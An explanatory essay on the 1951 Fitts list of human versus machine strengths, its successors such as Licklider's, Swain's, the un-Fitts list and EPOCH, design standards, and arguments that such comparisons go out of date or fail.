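# Human versus machine strengths: the Fitts list, its successors and why such lists go out of date

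## The 1951 list and the problem it addressed

Anyone who designs a system in which people and machines work together has to decide which parts of the work each will do. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, call this decision function allocation. The best-known aid to making it is the Fitts list, eleven short statements about what people did better than the machines of the mid-twentieth century and what the machines did better. Researchers and engineers have used, copied and argued over the list ever since. Part of the argument is about how long any such list stays true, because machines have changed enormously in that time while people have hardly changed.

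The list appeared in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), as part of a plan for research on air-traffic control. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with nine other psychologists. The ten chose not to credit chapters to individual authors. The list fills half of one of the report's 84 pages.

### What the report was for

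The Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body that planned the country's future navigation and traffic-control equipment, paid for the work, and the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology oversaw it. The committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, first discussed the project with Fitts in December 1949, and full-scale work began in June 1950. Fitts's co-authors were Alphonse Chapanis, F. C. Frick, W. R. Garner, J. W. Gebhard, Walter Grether, R. H. Henneman, W. E. Kappauf, E. B. Newman and Alexander C. Williams Jr. They came from six university laboratories and two military ones. They spent the summer visiting control centres and manufacturers, wrote a first draft during ten days in late August, then revised it three times with comments from more than twenty-five outside experts.

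The board wanted a long-range research programme and received one with nine objectives and twenty-one problem areas. Air-traffic control in 1950 relied largely on telephones and paper. A pilot filed a flight plan, which a radio station, an airline office or a control tower passed on to a control centre. A controller there wrote the flight on a paper strip and moved the strip across a board as position reports came in, mostly by telephone relay. Bryce Hartman, an assistant on the project, interviewed sixty senior controllers for the report. Of the thirty-five who worked in centres handling aircraft en route, all but one complained of slow communication. They told him that a call to another centre commonly took four minutes to get through, and that twelve-minute delays were frequent when a message went through an intermediary.

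Radar, computers and direct radio links all seemed likely to bring relief, and engineers were already proposing systems that would run with little human help. Fitts and his colleagues saw an opportunity for psychology. They argued that deciding whether to build a piece of equipment at all depends on first answering the question "What should men do and what should machines do?"

### Functions, and who performs them

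A function is a piece of work that a system must do, described without saying who or what does it. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), engineering psychologists usually identify a system's functions by starting from the output it must deliver and working backward to the conditions required to deliver it. They then predict whether automation or a person would meet each condition more reliably and economically. Function allocation means then deciding which functions go to people and which to machines.

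Hartman's account of the control centres gives an example. Aircraft waiting to land circle in a stack, one above another, and keeping track of which altitudes are taken is a function. Controllers performed it with paper and talk. A controller who wanted to send a flight through a colleague's sector usually walked across the room and asked him for a free altitude, and when both were busy they shouted. Some centres had by then installed an interlock, a panel of lights with a twin in the control tower, which showed at both ends which altitudes in the stack were free. The panel took over the record-keeping, while the controller still chose the altitude. The work stayed the same and only its allocation changed. Seventeen of the thirty-five centre controllers told Hartman that they wanted such a device.

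### The eleven statements

Having asked which functions should go to whom, the authors looked for a general answer in the abilities of each side. People, they concluded, appeared to surpass the machines of the day in the ability to:

1. detect a small amount of visual or acoustic energy
2. perceive patterns of light or sound
3. improvise and use flexible procedures
4. store very large amounts of information for long periods, and recall the relevant facts at the right time
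5. reason inductively
6. exercise judgment

Machines appeared to surpass people in the ability to:

1. respond quickly to control signals, and apply great force smoothly and precisely
2. perform repetitive, routine tasks
3. store information briefly and then erase it completely
4. reason deductively, which includes computation
5. handle highly complex operations, in the sense of doing many different things at once

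Several of these are easy to misread today. The first statement about humans concerns only the faintest signal a sense organ can register. The authors' examples were the flare of a match seen from fifteen miles away on a dark night, and a wire a sixteenth of an inch thick seen a quarter of a mile away against a clear sky. They granted in the same paragraph that instruments could respond to energy outside the range of eyes and ears. They used the phrase "perceiving patterns" for what psychologists call stimulus generalization. For example, a driver recognises his own car in any light, from any angle and however dusty it is, although the energy reaching his eyes is never the same twice.

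Fitts and his colleagues linked long-term memory to judgment. A controller facing a new kind of emergency draws on similar ones he has seen or merely heard about. Machines had difficulty picking the useful memory out of a very large store. Induction meant forming a new principle from many observations, and their example was the original idea behind Einstein's theory. Deduction meant working out what follows from given rules. A computer could run through every deduction from a set of postulates and discard the invalid ones, but a person had to supply the postulates.

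The statement about brief storage is partly about forgetting. This puzzles most modern readers, who expect it to be about how much a person can hold in mind. Many jobs require a worker to hold some data, use it, and clear it from memory before the next task, and the report says people have trouble clearing it. In an example not taken from the report, a controller can remember an altitude given to one aircraft and mistakenly apply it to the next. People are also unreliable at holding information in the first place. The report remarks that it is sometimes difficult to be sure a man has noticed and remembered a particular fact, which is why controllers often ask pilots to confirm critical information.

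The phrase "highly complex operations" is also easy to misread. It now suggests intellectual difficulty, but in the 1951 list it meant doing several things at once. The report described a person using his highest abilities as "essentially a one-channel computer", who attends to one problem at a time and at best switches quickly between two.

The evidence behind the eleven statements was uneven. For the senses and reaction time, Fitts and his colleagues had measurements. In one experiment, pilots wore blindfolds until they were disoriented, then saw either their instruments or the ground and had to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to move a control when they used the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. An automatic pilot would have responded far sooner. For judgment and improvisation, Fitts and his colleagues had little beyond general experience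 and the fact that nobody had yet built a machine with such abilities. They acknowledged that some of their statements were "little better than informed opinions".

The list's total of eleven items is somewhat arbitrary. The chapter discusses human strengths under five headings, then splits one of them in two for its closing list. The summary at the front of the report gives six strengths to each side because it lists speed and power separately. It also replaces judgment with "memory", although it already includes long-term storage. Writers who cite the list almost always mean the version on page 10.

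Hartman had meanwhile put much the same question to the controllers, asking which of their operations a machine could do as well or better. Eighteen of the thirty-five centre controllers named posting flight information on the boards, and sixteen named calculating and estimating. They did not think that machines could take over planning and decisions. Almost half of the twenty-five tower controllers could name nothing that a machine would do as well. The answers fit the psychologists' two columns well, but these were senior men speaking about their own jobs, which is some reason to discount their confidence that machines could not take over the important parts.

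### A rule, or a starting point

Read literally, the list means that a designer should automate every function that machines perform better and leave the others to the human operator (de Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*). The list's nickname, "MABA-MABA" ("men are better at, machines are better at"), encourages this reading. It first appeared in 1970, in an article on human factors in medicine by M. Rappaport, and became common in the 1980s. The nickname keeps the list's two columns but drops the original qualifiers "appear to" and "present-day".

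Before listing the human strengths, Fitts and his colleagues warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". New machines could shorten the list of human strengths, but nobody expected people to become stronger or faster at arithmetic. After the discussion, they called their conclusions a starting point and wrote that designers would need much more specific information to find the best division of labour. The first of their nine research objectives was to establish the relative abilities of men and machines at the critical functions of traffic control.

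Fitts and his colleagues also named considerations that a comparison of abilities leaves out. They thought there was probably one most efficient combination of people and machines for any fixed sum of money, but they did not try to work out the economics. Training costs and the length of a working life both depended on the equipment. Many controllers told them that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job.

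The literal reading still has some basis in the 1951 report. In explaining their first objective, Fitts and his colleagues observed that a decision to develop a machine usually implies a prior decision that it will do the job "better, faster, or more reliably than a man". They were describing how designers already thought and offering better facts for such decisions. De Winter and Dodou defend the list on roughly this ground. They treat it as a theory of which functions designers automate, rather than a method for choosing them, and concede that machines have improved too much for all eleven statements to hold.

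### Four roles for the operator

The comparison of abilities comes late in the chapter. Before it the authors set out four parts that a human operator might play in a future traffic-control system:

- Control is fully automatic, and people only build and maintain the equipment.
- Control is automatic, and a person monitors it and takes over in an emergency.
- Semi-automatic machinery does most of the work, and people routinely perform certain critical functions that call for reasoning, judgment and planning.
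- People keep primary control, with much better displays, computers and communication links to help them.

Fitts and his colleagues presented the four as a range of possibilities, not all equally feasible or desirable. They argued at length that one of them, having a person watch over an automatic process, often would not work, although engineers commonly assumed that it would. People doing long, inactive tasks grow bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. They cited Norman Mackworth's studies from 1949 and 1950.

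An alarm that woke the operator up would not solve the problem. To decide sensibly in an emergency, he must understand the traffic at that moment and just before it, so he has to have been following it closely all along. The authors concluded that monitoring was one of the worst kinds of work for keeping anyone that alert. They drew two rules from this, that a human task should provide activity and that it should be interesting in itself.

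Fitts and his colleagues proposed that machines monitor people, the reverse of the usual arrangement. On the railways, men had long kept the trains moving while mainly automatic equipment guarded against collisions. For aviation, they wanted devices that would prevent anyone, in the air or on the ground, from breaking a basic safety rule, such as by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A designer could not derive this advice from the list's eleven statements, because none of them covers monitoring. Not everyone involved accepted the premise that men are poor monitors. Viteles wrote in his foreword that readers might well question it, and the research programme lists it as a hypothesis to test, perhaps in power plants or at military lookout posts.

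Fitts and his colleagues were more tentative about overload. They thought people might be worth keeping in a system in case it became overloaded, because automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters in which, according to informed opinion, human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. But they called this generalization "highly problematical".

The last warning was that pilots may lose skills that automation takes over. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his ability to fly by hand, and one who always uses automatic landing equipment may lose the knack of landing without it. Airlines would then have to train pilots specially for the emergencies in which they needed those skills. Hartman found a similar problem already occurring on the ground. Controllers and their assistants sat on opposite sides of new flight progress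 boards, so an assistant could no longer see what his controller was doing. Two chief controllers told him that they had no assistant ready for promotion, although some had been in the job for over two years.

De Winter and Dodou hold that warnings like these anticipated the "ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 term for the ways automating a job can create new difficulties for the operator. The report's wording clearly supports them on takeover and loss of skill. They also credit Fitts and his colleagues with foreseeing that automation would change the nature of work. The passage they quote is weak evidence for this, since it says only that research would centre on reasoning and judgment if people kept the critical functions. The flight progress boards would have been better evidence, because a change of equipment that nobody had meant as a change in training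 had stopped the assistants from learning the job.

### Fitts on his own list

Fitts returned to the subject in a 1962 article on the functions of man in complex systems, which de Winter and Dodou quote. He argued that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they will have a mathematical model of it, and engineers should then be able to build a device that performs the function in the same way or better. A failure to build one "simply indicates our ignorance of the answers to fundamental problems of psychology". If so, the human column of the 1951 list consisted largely of functions that psychologists could not yet explain, and it would shrink as they learned more. Critics would soon question whether people and machines are comparable in this way at all. Fitts had already criticized the list himself, writing that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list" and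 that the effort had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

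## Expert judgement: later lists, handbooks and design standards

Fitts came to regret his list, but others kept writing new ones. Alphonse Chapanis, one of his co-authors, published his own version in 1960, and de Winter and Dodou name five more variants that appeared between 1970 and 1990. These later lists rest mainly on expert judgement, in which someone who knows the field considers what people and machines can do and writes down which is better at what. This method takes little effort and can cover many abilities at once. But experts can judge only the machines they have seen or can imagine, so readers need to know when each list was written and what information its author had.

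### Licklider's study of his own working day

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had a small measurement to draw on in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He wanted people and computers to work on a problem together in real time, which the computers of the 1950s did not allow. In his example, a commander who wanted a computer's help with a battle would spend a day with a programmer, then wait until the following week for a calculation that took 47 seconds.

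To find out where a computer would help, Licklider recorded what he did during working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his thinking time getting into a position to think. Once, he had to compare six sets of measurements of how well listeners understood speech in noise, and no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. After several hours of calculation to make the six sets comparable, he saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that one man watching himself was an inadequate sample, and that his main activity had been keeping records.

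Licklider concluded that machines could do most of this preparatory work better than people. In the partnership he imagined, people would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations for which the computer had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot the graphs and do the other clerical work that fills the time between decisions.

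Most of Licklider's division of tasks agrees with the 1951 columns, but he gave the machine somewhat more to do. Where there were enough data for a formal statistical analysis, the computer would make "elementary evaluations" of possible courses of action, a small part of what Fitts and his colleagues had called judgment. Licklider also expected it to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but only in a secondary role.

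Licklider seems to contradict the 1951 list directly on one point. The list put doing many things at once in the machine column, but Licklider wrote that human nervous systems have a great many channels active in parallel, while a computer performs only one or a few elementary operations at a time. Both descriptions can be right, because Fitts's group had attention in mind and Licklider was thinking of nerves and circuits. But a designer who had the short entries without the explanations would not know which to believe.

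Licklider did not expect his division to be permanent, and thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions people then considered their own. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". A study group on the Air Force's research needs had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He also warned that general statements about computers were risky because their capabilities were increasing almost daily. He still made some, because he thought certain differences between people and computers stood out regardless.

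### Swain's list at NASA

When NASA began to define a permanent space station, its planners needed to divide work between astronauts and machines. In *An Approach Toward Function Allocation Between Humans and Machines*, von Tiesenhausen (1982), of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, complained that designers had usually made such decisions without thinking about them or writing them down. He wrote his guidelines after a workshop on the human role in space. To compare human and machine abilities, he reprinted a list by Swain, a specialist in human error, from a paper on improving human performance in production.

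Swain's list has ten entries for machines and fourteen for people. All eleven statements of 1951 are recognisable in it, each in its original column. Swain split two of the machine statements in half and reworded a third, changing brief storage followed by complete erasure to the storage of large amounts of precise data for short periods. He added three machine strengths, including monitoring people or other machines, and eight human strengths, including fine manipulation, learning from experience and handling unexpected events.

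Over three decades of rapid progress in computing, no item moved from the human column to the machine column, and the human column grew faster than the machine column. This pattern is not a finding about machines.

Swain's wording closely repeats the 1951 report in places, which suggests that he built on the old list rather than making a new comparison of people and machines. He also added "Ability to perform when overloaded" as a human strength, without the doubts that Fitts and his colleagues had attached to the idea.

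Von Tiesenhausen did not trust the list entirely. He warned readers that several entries needed qualifying:

- People can monitor too, although Swain lists monitoring as a machine strength.
- Machines can also detect certain forms of energy, which Swain lists as a human strength.
- The deductive reasoning of machines seemed to cover only certain formats and to leave out purely qualitative reasoning.
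- The meaning of "judgment" was vague, and the word would cover deductive reasoning as well as finding new solutions and learning from experience.

His own guidelines are more useful than the list he borrowed. He wrote that "unique" human capabilities often stay unique only until technology catches up, and he marked at least three of these in his table as candidates for early automation. But he considered human limitations more or less permanent, and he put figures on them. People need about a tenth of a second to respond to a sound and about a second when they must choose among alternatives. They should not have tasks that demand sustained attention for long periods, such as more than twenty minutes.

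He also considered whether a task was worth astronauts' time, apart from who would do it better. Keeping the station running would take up their time without producing anything, so he wanted machines to do most of it. Experiments, construction and satellite repair were the reason for sending people, so he wanted people to have a major part in them. On this reasoning, an astronaut might keep a task that a machine could do and hand over one that the astronaut does well.

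### What each side needs from the other

By 2002 some researchers wanted to abandon the two columns of strengths. Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues offered an "un-Fitts list" in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (2002). It pairs machines' limits with the help they need from people, and people's abilities with their reasons for building machines.

In this list machines have little sensitivity to context. They recognise a change or an anomaly only if it fits their ontology, the set of categories they use to represent the world. They adapt only within the goals they have, and they are not aware that their model of the world is itself part of the world. They therefore need people to keep them in line with the context, stabilise them when the world changes, repair their categories and keep the model accurate. For example, a delivery-scheduling program with no category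 for flooded roads would keep sending vans down a flooded road until somebody added the category.

Hoffman and colleagues describe people as sensitive to context, quick to notice change and good at adapting to it. People build machines to stay informed of events, correct perceptions that reach them through instruments, bring about changes they want, and keep models of the world running continuously.

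The un-Fitts list was a response to the objection that the 1951 list dwelt on human shortcomings and encouraged designers to patch them. That is a fair complaint about how engineers used the 1951 list, but an odd one about its text, which has a longer column for people than for machines. The un-Fitts list emphasises human strengths. It describes people as "not limited" in sensitivity to context, with the qualification that this sensitivity depends on knowledge and attention. People lose attention on a long watch, so they also become less sensitive to context.

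The 2002 list introduced a new kind of entry but moved no ability from one column to the other. "Repair the machine's categories" is a job, and a designer who reads it knows that somebody must have the time, training and authority to do it. However, the entries are general claims without measurements, and they describe the programs their authors knew.

### Routine work and the left turn

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane drew a similar division in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They wanted to explain why computers had raised the demand for educated workers in the United States. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer. Record-keeping and repetitive assembly were routine, while forming hypotheses, persuading customers, managing people and driving a truck were not. They expected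 computers to replace workers in routine tasks, make workers more productive in non-routine problem-solving and communication, and have little effect on non-routine manual tasks such as cleaning and driving.

In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues used "routine" to mean repetitive. The economists called a task routine only if someone could write down the rules for doing it, however often it was repeated.

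Autor, Levy and Murnane had better evidence than most writers of lists. They combined official descriptions of American occupations with employment data from 1960 to 1998, and found that routine work had declined and non-routine cognitive work had grown where employers adopted computers fastest. This is good evidence of what employers had done with the computers of that period, but not of what later machines would be unable to do.

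In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane gave the example of a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to take in so much at once that they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce his behaviour. They were right about the rules, but their prediction failed, and driverless taxis now make the turn. The prediction assumed, without saying so, that a machine can do only what somebody has spelled out for it. Engineers got round this by training systems on examples.

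Moravec's paradox, a rule from robotics, had put driving on the human side for another reason. Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that things people find hard, such as playing draughts or passing intelligence tests, are comparatively easy for computers, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old child are very hard for them. His explanation was that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement and very little time on abstract reasoning, so people fail to notice how difficult the older skills are. The rule is a useful corrective to intuition about which abilities are harder to build into machines, but it does not predict when the harder ones will be achieved.

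### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings (2014) wrote *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* for engineers with no training in how people work with automation. She had taught such engineers for more than a decade, and she chose her scheme because it was the one that helped them understand the point. That is a sensible test of a teaching aid, but it does not show that the scheme is correct.

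Cummings started from a classification by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who in 1983 distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, such as holding an aircraft level by correcting small errors. Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure, as when a pilot sees a warning light and looks up the steps to take. Knowledge-based behaviour relies on a mental model to plan when no procedure fits. Her example was the captain who lost his engines over New York in 2009 and decided to land on the Hudson River. She added a fourth kind, expertise, which people gain only by using their knowledge under very different conditions. In her account, a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same number of hours.

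Cummings then asked how uncertain the situation is. Automation suits skill-based work if reliable sensors can detect the system's state and errors. It may suit rule-based work if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based work, it can organise and filter information. She judged human reasoning superior in matters of expertise, with automation as a teammate. The Hudson landing fits this division. The captain chose the river, while the aircraft's computers calculated the best gliding speed and kept the plane trimmed.

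Driving shows how the uncertainty condition works. Most of it is skill-based, which would make it a good candidate for automation, but it depends on vision, and Cummings thought computer vision was still far behind human sight. She said, for example, that a driverless car would have extreme difficulty with a traffic policeman's gestures. Like the economists, she saw obstacles to automating driving, but she attributed them to the sensors, so an engineer could check whether they still applied.

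Some of her evidence soon went out of date, and one piece was wrong when she used it. To show how immature machine learning was, she cited an algorithm that she said recognised cats in unlabelled images with only 15.8 per cent accuracy. That figure, from a 2012 paper by Quoc Le and colleagues, was their system's accuracy at sorting images into some 20,000 categories, a far harder task than spotting a cat. She concluded that knowledge-based reasoning and true expertise were outside the reach of computers "for now", which limited the claim to the time she was writing.

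Cummings also printed a table called Fitts's list. It compares people and machines on eight attributes and describes machine reasoning as tedious to program, but the eleven statements of 1951 do not mention programming. A Fitts list in a later article may therefore be a revision of the original.

### A list for generative AI

In 2024, Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew up a list of human capabilities with generative AI in mind. They named it EPOCH after its five groups: empathy and emotional intelligence; presence, networking and connectedness; opinion, judgment and ethics; creativity and imagination; and hope, vision and leadership. They scored the tasks that make up American occupations on these capabilities to estimate which jobs depend on them most.

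Only judgment survives by name from the human column of the 1951 list. Detecting faint signals, recognising patterns of light and sound, long-term memory and inductive reasoning have all gone. Most of the replacements are social or moral, and some are hardly abilities in Fitts's sense. If patients want a nurse to be physically present, or citizens want a judge who can be held responsible, a high test score is not enough for a machine to replace them. Entries of this kind depend on what people will accept from a machine, which can also change, though for different reasons than machine ability does.

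The five lists below all have something on each side, which EPOCH does not.

| Year | List | What the authors worked from | Given to people | Given to machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Licklider | A record of his own working hours | Goals, hypotheses, evaluation, very unlikely events | Calculating, plotting, testing models against data |
| 1982 | Swain's list, as printed by von Tiesenhausen | Apparently the 1951 list | The six strengths of 1951 and eight more, such as fine manipulation | The five strengths of 1951 and three more, such as monitoring |
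| 2002 | Hoffman and colleagues | Argument about the design of complex systems | Noticing context and change, repairing the machine's categories | Keeping people informed, running models continuously |
| 2003 | Autor, Levy and Murnane | Job descriptions and employment data, 1960 to 1998 | Problem-solving, persuasion, management, driving | Any task with explicit rules |
| 2014 | Cummings | A decade of teaching engineers | Expertise, especially under uncertainty | Skilled control with reliable sensors, well-tested rules |

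All the authors assign calculation and rule-following to the machine. The human side changes more over time, and even authors writing at the same time disagree about it. Only Swain's list includes fine manipulation. Handling unexpected events comes up repeatedly, under various names, probably because every author had in mind machines that could do only what somebody had prepared them for.

### How wording decides how long an entry lasts

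Judgement has been on the human side since Fitts's 1951 list. It appears in Swain's list, in Cummings's account of expertise and, seventy-three years after Fitts, in EPOCH. The entry has lasted largely because it is vague. Von Tiesenhausen noticed that the word is broad enough to include deductive reasoning, which the same list assigns to machines. De Winter and Dodou point out that statistical prediction already competed with human judgement by 2000, but this did not remove the entry from anyone's list. A defender can always reply that the machine was only calculating and that real judgement is something else. Because no result can contradict the entry, it does not help a designer decide whether a machine should assess loan applications.

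By contrast, a psychologist can test von Tiesenhausen's limit on attention by having people watch a screen for rare signals and counting how many they miss as the minutes pass. Von Tiesenhausen put the limit at about twenty minutes, and thirty-two years later Cummings put it at twenty to thirty. The entry has lasted because it describes people, who have not changed, and because it gives a figure that researchers can check.

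Precision also matters because a small change in the task can produce a very different answer. The data von Tiesenhausen collected include two figures for pitch. People can discriminate about 1,800 pure tones across the range of hearing, but when they have to identify a single tone by its pitch, they can distinguish only about seven categories. Whether people are "good at distinguishing pitch" therefore depends on which of these tasks the job requires.

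Precise statements about what machines cannot do go out of date much sooner than vague ones, but that is not a flaw. Levy and Murnane named a manoeuvre and the conditions for it, so anyone could see when their claim stopped being true. If they had written that people are better at coping with complex surroundings, others might still be repeating the claim with no way to tell whether it was true.

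Cummings's advice on skill-based work suggests a more durable form for entries in these lists. She said that automation is suitable if the sensors are reliable, which remains good advice as sensors improve because designers have to check the sensors they have. In her entry on expertise, she called human reasoning superior without giving any such condition, so that claim needs rechecking with every new generation of machines.

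### Handbooks and standards

A NATO research group reviewed the methods of human-factors analysis in use in several countries between 1988 and 1991, and concluded that those for function allocation were the weakest. Most of these techniques only stated that "man is better at" some things and machines at others, according to Beevis and Essens (1997), in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation*. The techniques did not measure how much better, so few of the analyses could be related to the performance of the whole system. The group held a workshop to find improvements, but participants reported only refinements, no new techniques, and judged that the approach had not changed significantly in three decades.

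Several official handbooks of the 1980s contained a Fitts-type list. De Winter and Dodou count among the variants of the list the 1980 handbook on human reliability that Swain and H. E. Guttman wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a 1987 US Department of Defense publication. They also cite a late-1990s review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

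The main design standards instead state what an allocation must achieve. The 1999 revision of MIL-STD-1472, the US military's standard for human engineering, required designers to divide functions so that the necessary precision, speed, safety and reliability were reached with the fewest people and the lowest skill levels possible. The Department of Defense revised the standard in 2012 and again in 2020. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guide called NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012, to review the human-factors work of companies that want to build or modify a plant. The companies have to explain how they allocated functions and on what basis.

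The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) came closest to a list in its 1999 standard on human-centred design, ISO 13407. It listed factors on which designers should compare people with technology, including reliability, speed, accuracy, strength and flexibility of response, but did not specify which was better on each. It also warned against automating whatever the technology can do and leaving the rest to the users. In 1960, Licklider had described systems designed this way, whose operators were left with the functions that engineers had failed to automate. ISO replaced the standard in 2010 with ISO 9241-210, which it revised in 2019.

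NASA has also moved towards guidance on process. After the 1982 list, it published *Human Integration Design Processes* (2014) and the *HSI Practitioner's Guide* (2015), where HSI stands for human systems integration. In the foreword to version 2.0 of its HSI handbook, NASA (2021) treats the interface with people as another part of a system to integrate, as critical as the hardware.

These intervals are long compared with the pace of change in current AI. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but the revisions of the documents above were mostly eight to thirteen years apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted in 2026 that the top model on its capabilities index, which combines scores on many tests, had changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, a five-year revision cycle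 would span about 37 such stays, and the eight years between the last two revisions of MIL-STD-1472 would span about 60.

The comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect. Epoch's index ranks models against each other, so a new leader may be only slightly better than the last, and may have improved at things that machines already did better than people. Seventeen changes of leader therefore do not imply seventeen changes to a Fitts list. Still, any entry that begins "machines cannot" is a claim about the best machine available, and a committee that meets every few years cannot keep such a claim current. The standards that ask designers to justify their allocation avoid this problem, but they leave each designer to find out what current machines can do.

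## Theoretical argument: whether people and machines can be compared

A designer who checks what current machines can do still has to compare them with people. Since the 1960s a number of researchers have argued that this comparison makes no sense, or that designers cannot use its result to decide how to divide the work. If these researchers are right, even an up-to-date Fitts list is a mistake, and revising it more often will not help.

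### The paradox of comparability

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan wrote in 1963 that the facts in all the existing versions of the Fitts list were correct. But he objected, in a passage quoted by de Winter and Dodou, that "to the extent that man becomes comparable to a machine" nobody really needs him any more, since a machine can replace him. By this argument, designers who start by comparing people with machines would end up removing people from the system.

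Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. To compare a person with a machine, a designer must describe what the person does in the terms engineers use for machines, such as speed, force and accuracy.
2. An exact description in those terms is a specification.
3. Engineers can in principle build anything they can specify, and the machine will then do the job at least as well as the person.
4. So every function that allows a comparison will pass to a machine, and the human column can only shrink.

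James Reason, a psychologist known for his work on human error, made the point more briefly in 1987, arguing that a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly and that any other task needs the "ill-defined flexibility" of a person. Fitts had also connected describing a task with building a machine to do it in his 1962 article, a year before Jordan. He thought a function that nobody could mechanise showed a gap in psychology, and he did not think the connection refuted anything.

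The opening step treats two kinds of description as one. Comparing performance requires an exact description of the task, so that both sides face the same conditions and scoring, but not a description of how the person does it. Fitts's group timed pilots levelling an aircraft, and anyone could have compared those times with an autopilot's without a theory of how pilots think. But an engineer building the machine also needs a method, which a description of the task does not supply. The rules of chess define winning exactly, yet engineers needed decades to build a program that could beat the best players.

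The claim that engineers can build the machine holds only "in principle", with no date or price. A designer choosing equipment this year has to leave a function with people if nobody has built the machine yet or the project cannot afford it. Jordan's conclusion is therefore only a forecast that the human column will get shorter at an unknown rate, a possibility that Fitts and his colleagues had already allowed for in 1951. The forecast also depends on the functions staying the same while machines take them over one by one, but new machines create functions too, such as checking their output, and some of these fall to people.

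De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious because the 1951 list credited people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically. Fitts and his colleagues wrote, for example, that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that reasons inductively. In the foreword, Viteles quoted a warning against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour. This argument answers the charge that Fitts's group had reduced people to machines, but it does little to rebut the prediction that the human column will shrink. De Winter and Dodou write as if nobody could ever describe these abilities mechanically, whereas Fitts's group wrote only that nobody had built an inductive machine yet. De Winter and Dodou themselves note elsewhere in the article that machine learning has since brought inductive reasoning to computers. An entry that depends on nobody knowing how to specify an ability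 goes out of date once someone works out how to specify it.

Machine learning also removes the need to describe a function before building a machine to perform it, a need that Jordan, Reason and Fitts all assumed. As with the left turn across traffic, engineers can train a system to recognise faces without anyone writing down how people do it. De Winter and Dodou cited work from 2009 in which computers recognised faces better than people under certain circumstances. The human column can therefore shrink faster than psychology advances, and being unable to explain how people perform a function is no longer a good reason to keep it there.

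A lack of measurements has been a more practical obstacle than any paradox. Jamieson and Skraaning recall that in 1985, nearly thirty-five years after the Fitts report called for data on human performance, a researcher named Price still found methods of function allocation hard to apply. The methods assumed that designers had large quantities of these data and could adjust them to the conditions of a new system. Even a designer who accepts that people and machines are comparable cannot compare them numerically without such data.

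### The substitution myth

Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected the lists on different grounds in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. They argued against the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Woods and two colleagues had named this belief the substitution myth in 1997.

Anyone who divides a job with a Fitts list assumes that one function can be moved between person and machine without changing the rest of the job. A light bulb can be replaced this way because the lamp is the same afterwards. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, observe that parts are interchangeable only if they do not interact and do not wear noticeably. A person and a machine on the same job do interact. The person has to set the machine up, give it usable input, interpret its output and notice when it goes wrong, none of which was part of the job before.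 The person also gets less practice at whatever the machine now does. A comparison made before the change therefore describes a worker whose job and skills are no longer the same.

Dekker and Woods concluded that the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines are not fixed, so nobody can read them off a list. They advised developers to stop asking who does what and instead ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

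*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a household robot. Its owner no longer does the chore but has to set the robot's goals, watch its progress and correct it, which takes a different kind of skill. The paper also cites what Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems. When new technology makes a system more efficient, the people who run it use the gain to demand more work at a faster pace, so the operator's workload does not fall as much as the designer promised.

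Hollnagel and Dekker retell a case from a 1996 study by Richard Cook and Woods, who watched anaesthetic teams adapt to new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. The teams needed to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, but the equipment did not show these in a usable form when it was switched on. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the pressure sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. A designer using a Fitts list would rightly have given the measuring and plotting of blood pressure to the machine, but could not have predicted the technicians' new routine from the list.

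Hollnagel and Dekker also explain why work of this kind tends to fall on the person. They treat the machine as a finite automaton, a mathematical description consisting of inputs, outputs and internal states, with rules that give the next state and the output for each combination of present state and input. If no rule covers what the user does, the machine does nothing or returns to a default state. If it misreads what the user did, it may end up in a state that nobody anticipated. The designer therefore has to restrict users to the inputs that the rules cover, as an on-screen menu does, and so treats the users as automata too. But people interpret a display in more ways than any designer can list, and Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems work only because people vary what they do to fill the gaps in the design.

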